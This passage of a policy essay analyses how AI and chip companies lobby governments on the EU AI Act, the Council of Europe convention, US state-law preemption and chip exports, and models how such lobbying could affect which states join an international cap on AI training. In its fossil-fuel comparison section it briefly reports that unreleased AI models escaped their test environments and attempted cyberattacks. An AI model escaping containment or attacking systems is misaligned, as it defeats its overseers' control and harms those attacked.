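The companies won only part of what they wanted. Under the deal of December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright, though providers of some open models have lighter duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The three governments had wanted none of these duties to be binding. The deal kept codes of practice, but as a way for companies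 to show that they comply with the law.

The threshold for systemic risk was more favorable to European companies. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (word fragment), times the number of tokens it trains on. Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, uses about 13 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed about 130 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, far more than any developer was known to use. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 above the threshold. The stricter duties therefore fell first on American companies, as either a government protecting Mistral or a regulator worried about the most capable models would have wanted.

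Macron complained about the result within days, and France was among the last to drop its objections before governments approved the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard arguments about European independence. Aleph Alpha moved away from competing on large models later in 2024. These events show that it was risky for the governments to base their 2023 negotiating position on the prospects of two start-ups, but they are not evidence that the governments were insincere.

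In July 2025, after the EU had adopted its AI Act, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, while leaving the main duties for general-purpose models in place. The delay resembles what the companies had requested, but any of several other factors might have been enough to cause it. France and Germany had also asked for a delay, the American government had been criticizing European technology rules, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

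### Private companies in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not cap the training of models. The hardest dispute was whether it would apply to private companies.

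The United States took part as an observer and wanted the convention to cover only public authorities unless a country chose to include companies. The news site Euractiv reported at the time that Britain, Canada and Israel were among those supporting an exemption for companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered, as they would be under the AI Act.

Article 3 of the final text is a compromise. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. Activities to protect national security are exempt, and national defense is outside the convention. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden.

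More than 90 civil society organizations had objected to the proposed exemption in an open letter, and some critics described it as a gift to technology companies. The companies stood to benefit, and several of the largest had access through a formal partnership with the Council of Europe. But the claim that they were behind the American position is unproven. The known evidence consists of government positions, leaked drafts and critics' objections, and none of it shows an official adopting a company's request.

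One reason for the gap is that governments moved the drafting into states-only meetings in early 2023. The United States had asked for this because it did not want outsiders to see its negotiating positions. The decision kept out the campaigners and made it harder to trace anyone else's influence.

The American position has a plausible explanation that does not involve lobbying. Congress had passed no general law on AI. A convention that bound private companies would have required such a law, whereas the executive branch could already instruct federal agencies. American negotiators who remembered Kyoto had reason to avoid promises that Congress would not carry out. Company pressure may be part of why Congress had passed no law, but it would then have affected the negotiation only indirectly, through domestic legislation.

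### The vote of 99 to 1

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal protection from state AI rules. The US House of Representatives later passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and venture capitalists supported a moratorium, while Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

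The opposition was unusually broad, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, child safety groups and musicians. Many of them objected to the federal government taking power from the states rather than to AI companies.

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate opposition to the idea, much as the 95 to 0 vote for the Byrd-Hagel resolution overstated agreement about climate. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. By then, senators had nothing to gain from defending it. The vote does show that the companies could not assemble a majority.

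Supporters tried again in December, this time with Trump's backing, to add a similar measure to the defense bill, but they failed. Some Republicans had again objected (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). That same week, Huang had told members of Congress that different rules in different states would hold back AI. The White House supported him on both chip exports and state laws, but he got what he wanted in the bill only on chip exports. Later in December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the companies part of what Congress had refused them, though the next president can cancel it.

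### What separated the wins from the losses

Companies usually won when someone powerful in the government already agreed with them. Sacks wanted more chip sales abroad, and Macron wanted a French AI company. When officials were nearly united against a request, as they were over Blackwell, even frequent conversations with the president did not help. Putnam found something similar at the Bonn summit of 1978, where outside pressure worked by strengthening an existing faction. This makes companies' influence hard to measure, because a faction that wins with a company's help might have won without it.

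Support from the executive was not enough when another body had to agree. The Senate and the European Parliament both resisted, and neither depended on the officials the companies had persuaded. A more powerful foreign government can also outweigh a company's influence at home, as happened with ASML.

Governments' security and industrial policy goals often matched company interests. Officials who wanted the world to run on American chips had a strategic reason to let Nvidia sell them, and those who wanted a European alternative to OpenAI had a strategic reason to spare Mistral. At Kyoto, by contrast, the State Department and the coal industry plainly wanted different things, and the files contain officials' complaints about lobbyists. Security concerns could also work against a company, as they did against Nvidia over Blackwell and again in November 2026.

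These cases are also biased toward disputes, because journalists write about requests that lead to them. Quiet successes are probably missing, so the cases may understate how often companies get what they want on technical details that nobody else is watching.

Researchers may get better evidence on Nvidia sooner than they did on the climate negotiations, for which they often had to wait decades. Scott announced he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, have also promised investigations. Emails from before the H20 and H200 decisions could show whether officials adopted Huang's arguments or already held them.

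### The American position on international AI governance

The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI since it took office. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote in the General Assembly against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, and its delegate said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate.

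Officials have argued that heavy rules would slow innovation, that international bodies are open to Chinese influence, and that each country should govern AI according to its own interests. These arguments rest on the belief that the United States is in a race it must win. Scott, a Republican, opened the December 2026 hearing by saying that losing the race was "not an option".

The policy accepts some restrictions. The United States tells other countries which chips they may resell and to whom, and in September 2025 Trump proposed an international effort to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. But the US government prefers controls it can set and change by itself. Its announcement of the November 2026 chip rule included both a promise to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and new limits on who may use that technology.

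That phrase is very close to Huang's testimony, in which he told senators that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Nvidia's interests and the administration's policy clearly overlap here. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who lead three major American developers, have all called for some form of international cooperation. They risk little by saying so while no treaty is on offer, and their companies may lobby differently if one appears. For now, though, they are publicly more open to international rules than the government is, so its refusal is hard to explain as something the developers asked for.

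## How producer lobbying could affect which states join a limit on AI

Governments are not yet negotiating a limit on AI, so any account of how companies would influence one is a projection. The climate talks suggest what companies might try, and the disputes over chips and AI rules show that some already have enough access to governments to try it. Whether lobbying would keep a state out depends on what the state would gain from the limit, who would lose from it and what the state's rivals do.

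### A state's decision in numbers

Suppose a state would gain 10 from an AI limit, mainly through a lower risk of accidents and misuse, and lose 7. (The numbers are invented.) AI developers and chipmakers bear 5 of the 7, and everyone else bears 2. The state as a whole has a net gain of 3 from joining.

A government under pressure from producers counts their losses more heavily than other people's. If it gives those losses an extra weight of *w*, it sees a gain of 10 − 7 − 5*w*, which is positive when *w* is below 0.6. A government with a weight of 0.4 sees a gain of 1 and joins, while one with a weight of 0.8 sees a loss of 1 and refuses.

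Now suppose a sponsored study overstates the total cost by a fifth, so the government believes it is 8.4. Producers know their true losses and lobby accordingly, so the extra weight still applies to 5. The threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.32, and the government with a weight of 0.4 now refuses. (If the pressure also grew with the inflated estimate, the threshold would be 0.27.) If the study overstates the cost by half, the government believes it is 10.5 and refuses even if it gives producers' losses no extra weight.

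Lobbyists could get the same result by casting doubt on the benefit. Lowering the estimated benefit from 10 to 8.6 has the same effect as raising the cost by a fifth. The Global Climate Coalition attacked both the science and the economics of climate policy. With AI, the benefit may be the easier target, because it depends on the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

Some producers might gain from a limit, for instance if it kept new competitors out. If producers gained 2 and everyone else lost 9, the state would still gain 3, and lobbying would favor joining. Lobbying could also lead a state to join a treaty that leaves it worse off. If the benefit were 6 instead of 10, the state would lose 1 by joining, but a government that gave producers an extra weight above 0.5 would join anyway.

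The benefit also depends on what rivals do. Suppose states A and B both face the original numbers, but a state that limits its developers alone gets a benefit of only 2, because the other state's developers keep training dangerous models. A's government gives its producers an extra weight of 0.8, so it refuses to join. B's government gives its producers no extra weight and would have joined alongside A, but on its own B would lose 7 to gain 2, so it refuses too. The extra weight A's government gives its producers therefore keeps both states out, and each forgoes a gain of 3.

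A researcher who studied only state B would find little lobbying, and officials who sincerely believed the limit was a bad deal. That would look like good evidence for the national-cost view, even though producer influence in state A had led both states to refuse. Australia in 2002 may have been partly in B's position, since its ministers cited the American withdrawal as a reason for staying out of Kyoto.

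### Two models with opposite results

Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017) formally model this kind of reasoning for climate treaties in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*. Each government in the model cares about national welfare and about contributions from two lobbies, one for producers and one for environmental groups. The extra weight in the example corresponds to the share of the producers' interest that their lobby represents, multiplied by the value the government places on a dollar of contributions relative to a dollar of national welfare. If the lobby represents 80 percent of the producers' interest and the government values a dollar of contributions at 75 cents of welfare, the extra weight is 0.6.

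When lobbies offer money for or against joining, a stronger producer lobby never enlarges the treaty and may shrink it, and a stronger environmental lobby has the opposite effect. The example suggests that a lobby opposing the producers need not be very strong. State A's government counts joining as a loss of 1, and because the benefits are worth 10, giving them an extra weight of just over 0.1 would outweigh that loss. But as Olson described, those benefits are spread over people who have little reason to organize.

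Marchiori and colleagues also studied a game in which governments first decide whether to join a treaty, and companies lobby only afterwards, over how deeply to cut emissions. More governments join when the producer lobby is stronger. Joining commits a government to deeper cuts, so its producers have more to lose and will pay more to weaken those cuts. A government that wants contributions therefore has a reason to join.

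Lobbying can have a large effect on membership. Without it, this type of model supports a treaty of only three countries, because members of a larger one would do better by leaving. If there is no environmental lobby, the model's equations give a stable treaty of 5 countries at an extra weight of 0.3, 15 countries at 0.5, and every country above about 0.62. The state in the example refuses at almost the same weight, so the timing of the lobbying can reverse its effect on membership. Lobbying also makes each member cut less for any given number of members, so a larger treaty is not necessarily better.

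What happened in Japan and Canada resembles the game in which companies lobby after governments join. Producers there failed to stop ratification of the Kyoto Protocol and then won lenient terms at home. AI companies would probably lobby earlier, because they would learn of a treaty long before any government ratified it, and several already have lobbyists. The model also assumes that countries are identical, but the United States and China train most of the leading AI systems. Where governments differ enough in what they gain from a treaty, producer lobbying can make the treaty less stable.

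### Narrower mandates

If a government gives its negotiators no authority to discuss binding limits, a lobby can succeed before talks begin, without anyone having to refuse such limits in public.

The proposals made before President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 show how much a mandate can vary. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wanted a treaty to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, suggested that the two governments agree on how to define urgent safety concerns, share research and explore slowing down. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and preparations for verifying them. A developer that opposed limits could easily accept guidelines.

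Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the US-China summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026), Yang reports that the summit ended with a two-month extension of the countries' trade truce. It did not produce an AI limit.

Crediting companies with that outcome would be speculation, because the Trump administration already opposed international control of AI. Good evidence of company influence would be a series of draft instructions to negotiators in which a binding limit appears early and disappears after officials meet a company. The evidence would be stronger if the company's wording replaced the limit, and much weaker if the Defense Department had asked for the same deletion first.

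### Conditions on rivals

It is harder to tell whether lobbying is behind a demand that rivals accept equal limits, because a government might insist on this without any lobbying. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The Byrd-Hagel resolution showed that such a demand can also rule out the treaty under negotiation.

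The United States and China may disagree about what equal limits on AI would mean. If both stopped training at once, the United States would keep its lead, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place. If both could train up to the same cap, China could catch up, and the leading American developers would object. A lobby could therefore support equal limits in principle but insist on the version that the other country would refuse.

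To tell whether a condition is sincere or meant to block a treaty, researchers could look at what its supporters do when the rival country starts to meet it. If companies demanded that China accept inspections, then promptly asked for something else when it did, that would suggest they had wanted to stop the treaty. Internal documents that discuss the condition as a tactic would be stronger evidence. AI companies already cite the race with China to argue against state laws, so they would probably use the same argument against a treaty.

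### Cost estimates as official fact

An estimate that industry helped pay for can become part of a government's negotiating case, as ABARE's did. The AI equivalent would be an official assessment that took its central estimate from a company's study or from a model outsiders could not check.

Officials would probably depend on companies for data even if they made their own estimates. Developers know how much computing power they plan to use and what they expect their next models to earn, and few other people do. A company could therefore influence an estimate it didn't fund by choosing which data to share.

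To show that this had happened, a researcher would have to trace a number from the company to the official document, then check that officials had not already made up their minds. The example suggests examining governments with weights between 0.32 and 0.6, because an overstatement of a fifth changes the decision only for them. Governments below that range join anyway, and those above it would have refused even with accurate figures. This route is still a projection, because the industry's best-known cost studies concern export controls and the EU's AI Act.

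### Special terms and exemptions

Australia won a generous emissions target through a little-noticed sentence about land clearing. An AI treaty would offer many similar opportunities because it would depend heavily on technical definitions.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and could use only techniques on an official list. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations. The draft allows for specialized uses such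 as self-driving cars and leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex.

Each of these provisions would greatly benefit some company. A developer with a strong existing model would want a higher limit on further training, which would not help a newcomer. A chipmaker would want a definition that left out its next product. Outsiders would find such requests hard to follow, and officials could not write the definitions without the companies' help.

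A clause that fits only one company or country is a reason to suspect that lobbying shaped it, especially if the company proposed it, but a government may want the same exemption for its own reasons. A special term may bring in a state that would otherwise refuse, but it may not be enough. Australia got a lenient target under the Kyoto Protocol and still stayed out for almost a decade. Applying this to AI is a projection, though the dispute over general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act shows that governments will fight over such details to protect a domestic developer.

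### A blocked ratification

An AI limit that bound private companies in the United States would probably need either a new law or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In the example, a treaty worth 3 to the country would fail if 34 senators gave producers an extra weight above 0.6, even if the president and the other 66 senators gave them none. A lobby could therefore block a treaty without winning over the public or either party.

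The industry's super PACs already spend money to defeat legislators who support tougher AI rules. They might do the same to senators who supported a treaty, but this is a projection. To test it, researchers could compare senators who publicly favored a limit and later faced heavy industry spending with similar supporters who did not. They would need to account for the possibility that companies may have targeted senators who were already wavering.

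Researchers may never have a Senate vote on an AI treaty to study. Clinton expected the Senate to reject the Kyoto Protocol, so he never submitted it, and a president who expected the same of an AI treaty might not even sign it. The useful records would then be the White House's private counts of likely votes and its explanation of why senators would vote that way.

### Pledges in place of a treaty

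Of the six routes, AI companies and governments have so far taken only voluntary pledges, although no one was offering a binding limit at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the safety commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which more than 80 states and organizations endorsed, including the United States and China. The White House accord followed in September 2026. It is still uncertain whether such pledges will take the place of a treaty.

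A pledge can also be a first step. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China and continues with confidential disclosures about powerful systems and data centers. Negotiations on binding limits begin only in the third stage. They present this as more realistic than trying to adopt the whole agreement at once.

The content of a pledge gives some indication of whether it will lead to a binding limit or substitute for one. A pledge to report chip counts and give advance notice of large training runs would give negotiators something to build on, while a general promise to act responsibly would not. It would be stronger evidence of substitution if a company or official cited the pledge as a reason not to negotiate, much as American companies in the early 1990s offered voluntary programs in place of binding emission cuts.

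### Who must join first

The rules for bringing a treaty into force determine how much damage one reluctant government can do. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after ratification by countries with 55 percent of the industrialized world's emissions, so the American refusal to ratify gave Russia and Japan great bargaining power. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, including three from member states, but it does not cap AI training.

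Proposals for an AI limit differ widely on membership. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that any two states could bring into force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined when it considers how a cap might end.

| Proposal | Who joins first | Cap on a training run | Notice to withdraw |
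|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Any two states | 10²⁴ operations | 6 months |
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | 10²⁴ operations | 12 months, and the loss of all large chip clusters |
| Finke | NATO countries and China | Not specified | 4 months |

Under Miotti's rule, no single government could stop the treaty from taking effect, but it might take effect between two states that train no advanced models. A state with a large AI industry would have little reason to ratify early, because it would have to limit its own training while its rivals went on training, like state B in the example. Requiring both the United States and China to ratify first would protect each of them from that, but it would also let either one block the treaty.

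Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China would have the decisive say. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their draft agreement puts both countries on a governing council that acts by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions if necessary. States outside the agreement could not get AI chips. Any state that tried to build superintelligence could face sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

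A ban on selling chips to countries outside the treaty would change the calculation for most countries. Suppose the ban added a loss of 4 for state A if it stayed out. Its government perceives a loss of only 1 from joining, so it would join despite its producers' opposition. This works only on countries that others can cut off, and nobody is in a good position to do that to the United States. The ban would also give chipmakers another reason to oppose the treaty, since it would block sales to every country that stayed out. Nvidia has fought controls on sales to just one large country.

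The consensus rule also means that a company that wanted a looser limit would only have to persuade one government to block every reduction in the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, so the cap has to fall to stay equally strict. They propose restricting research to slow this trend and letting a technical body adjust the thresholds, but the United States and China could each veto that body's decisions.

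Lobbying would therefore continue after states had joined. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard at meeting whatever conditions would relax the limit, whether or not the danger had passed. Others might spend money to keep the limit in place after it was no longer useful. If the treaty had a fixed term, the renewal date would be an obvious time for everyone to lobby governments. Finke nevertheless recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limit, because nobody yet knows what those conditions should be.

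Exit rules can also affect whether states join. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes leaving very difficult, which would reassure a state that feared its rival might quit. But a government that is unsure about joining may prefer a treaty it can easily leave, and companies opposed to joining would have a strong argument that the commitment was irreversible. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a large data center has taken. The aim is to let members leave in time to stay ahead of a non-member that has started building one.

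### How far the comparison with fossil fuels holds

AI companies look like a more formidable lobby than the coal and oil companies were, for several reasons. There are fewer of them, so they can more easily share the cost of a campaign. Their stakes are larger relative to their size, particularly for Nvidia. They also have a stronger argument about competition from China. American opponents of Kyoto warned that factories would move there over many years, but an American AI developer can say that China would overtake the United States within months.

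However, the AI industry is more divided than the Global Climate Coalition's members were in the early 1990s. Goldstein and Salib report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in September 2026, after powerful unreleased models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Anthropic then delayed a training run, even though this put it at some disadvantage. No large coal company ever closed a mine to show that it supported emission limits. Companies risk little by making public statements while no treaty is on offer, but these statements would make it awkward for them to campaign openly against one.

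Some developers might also profit from a limit that held back their competitors. If those gains were large enough, their lobbying would bring states into the treaty instead of keeping them out. The companies' support would then be poor evidence that the treaty was in the public interest, and outsiders would have to check whether the treaty reduced risk or mainly reduced competition.

Military motives are probably the most serious problem for the comparison. If officials in the example thought that giving up a military advantage would add 4 to the state's costs, the total would be 11, and they would refuse a benefit of 10 even without lobbying. Companies might still campaign loudly, and an observer could easily attribute the refusal to their lobbying.

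Offering to exempt military systems could help separate the two motives. A government that accepted would have been worried mainly about defense, while one that still refused would probably have had commercial or other reasons. The test would be imperfect, because the same model can serve both an army and a bank. An exemption might also make the limit worthless, and Miotti's draft covers both civilian and military development for that or a similar reason.

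The comparison with fossil-fuel lobbying is weakest for China. Chinese AI companies depend on the state for permission to operate and often for chips and money, and Beijing has steered them away from American chips. A government that can overrule its companies like this is unlikely to refuse a treaty mainly because they asked it to. China's leaders may still protect those companies for strategic reasons, and may be influenced by a favored company such as Huawei in judging what is possible. Researchers have little chance of finding out whether this happens, since China does not publish lobbying reports or release cabinet papers.

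The fossil-fuel comparison may fit some other countries better than it fits either superpower. The Netherlands and France do not expect to win a race for superintelligence, but each has a company that is very important to its government. Their participation would also matter, because ASML's machines are essential to making the most advanced chips.

### Disclosure, independent estimates and compensation

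The simplest remedy is to require disclosure of sponsors. A useful rule would make agencies and witnesses name the sponsor every time they cite a figure, because a note in the original study doesn't stop people from citing its figures without naming the sponsor, as Mobil and Senator Hagel did in 1997. The rule would cover funding for models and data as well as for reports.

Disclosure would help officials decide how closely to examine an estimate, but it would not show whether the estimate was right. Companies could also still shape a mandate or an exemption in private meetings. Governments could reveal more of this influence by promptly publishing records of those meetings and the text that companies propose. They would resist publishing anything that exposed their negotiating positions, though they could release those records after the talks.

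Independent cost estimates would correct an inflated figure, which in the example would raise the threshold from 0.32 back to 0.6. A government with a weight of 0.4 would then join, but one with a weight of 0.8 still would not. Independent estimates can also be high, as the Energy Information Administration's were for Kyoto.

The 1998 comparison of Kyoto models is a better precedent than any single estimate, because it put several groups' assumptions side by side. A similar comparison for a limit on AI should also estimate the limit's benefits, which almost all the Kyoto studies left out. The range of estimates would be very wide, since economists disagree about how much future AI models would add to growth and experts disagree about how dangerous those models would be. Publishing it would at least make it harder for a lobby to present one end of the range as settled.

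Compensation would directly reduce the producers' losses. State A's government would join if its taxpayers gave the producers 1.25, a quarter of what they stood to lose. If State B paid instead, about 0.6 would be enough, because foreign money would make A richer as well as reduce the producers' losses. B would gain 3 from A's participation. Such a deal would be much harder to arrange between real governments, particularly those of the United States and China, but the example shows that full compensation may be unnecessary.

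Scher and colleagues propose something similar for the owners of AI chips. Governments could buy the chips, or the owners could keep them in monitored facilities and continue running existing models, perhaps with subsidized electricity. Scher and colleagues also cite a center founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, which could be a model for AI researchers who lost their jobs.

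These payments would not reach the companies with the most to lose. A chipmaker has already sold its chips and stands to lose future sales instead. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia makes about $260 billion a year in profit, and no legislature is likely to replace much of that. Payments could also encourage companies to buy more chips before the treaty took effect, in the hope that governments would buy them back.

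Some economic models suggest that returning money to producers can lead more countries to join a treaty. In a summary published by the Berlin School of Economics, Hagen and Schopf (2024) write that if governments return the revenue from an emissions tax to companies, those companies lobby to raise the international price of their product. That narrows the gap between countries inside and outside the treaty, so fewer are tempted to free-ride. The result depends on a tax and a traded commodity, so it may not apply to a cap on AI training. A government could test the idea by charging developers for the right to train large models and returning part of the money to those that complied.

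The difference between the two games studied by Marchiori and colleagues suggests a remedy that requires no spending. A government could decide whether to join before negotiating with companies over how to carry out the limit. The guaranteed yes-or-no vote that Congress adopted for trade agreements in 1974 worked somewhat like this, because it stopped legislators from reopening the terms. Companies could still lobby on the vote itself. Japan and Canada also show the risk of leaving all the details until later.
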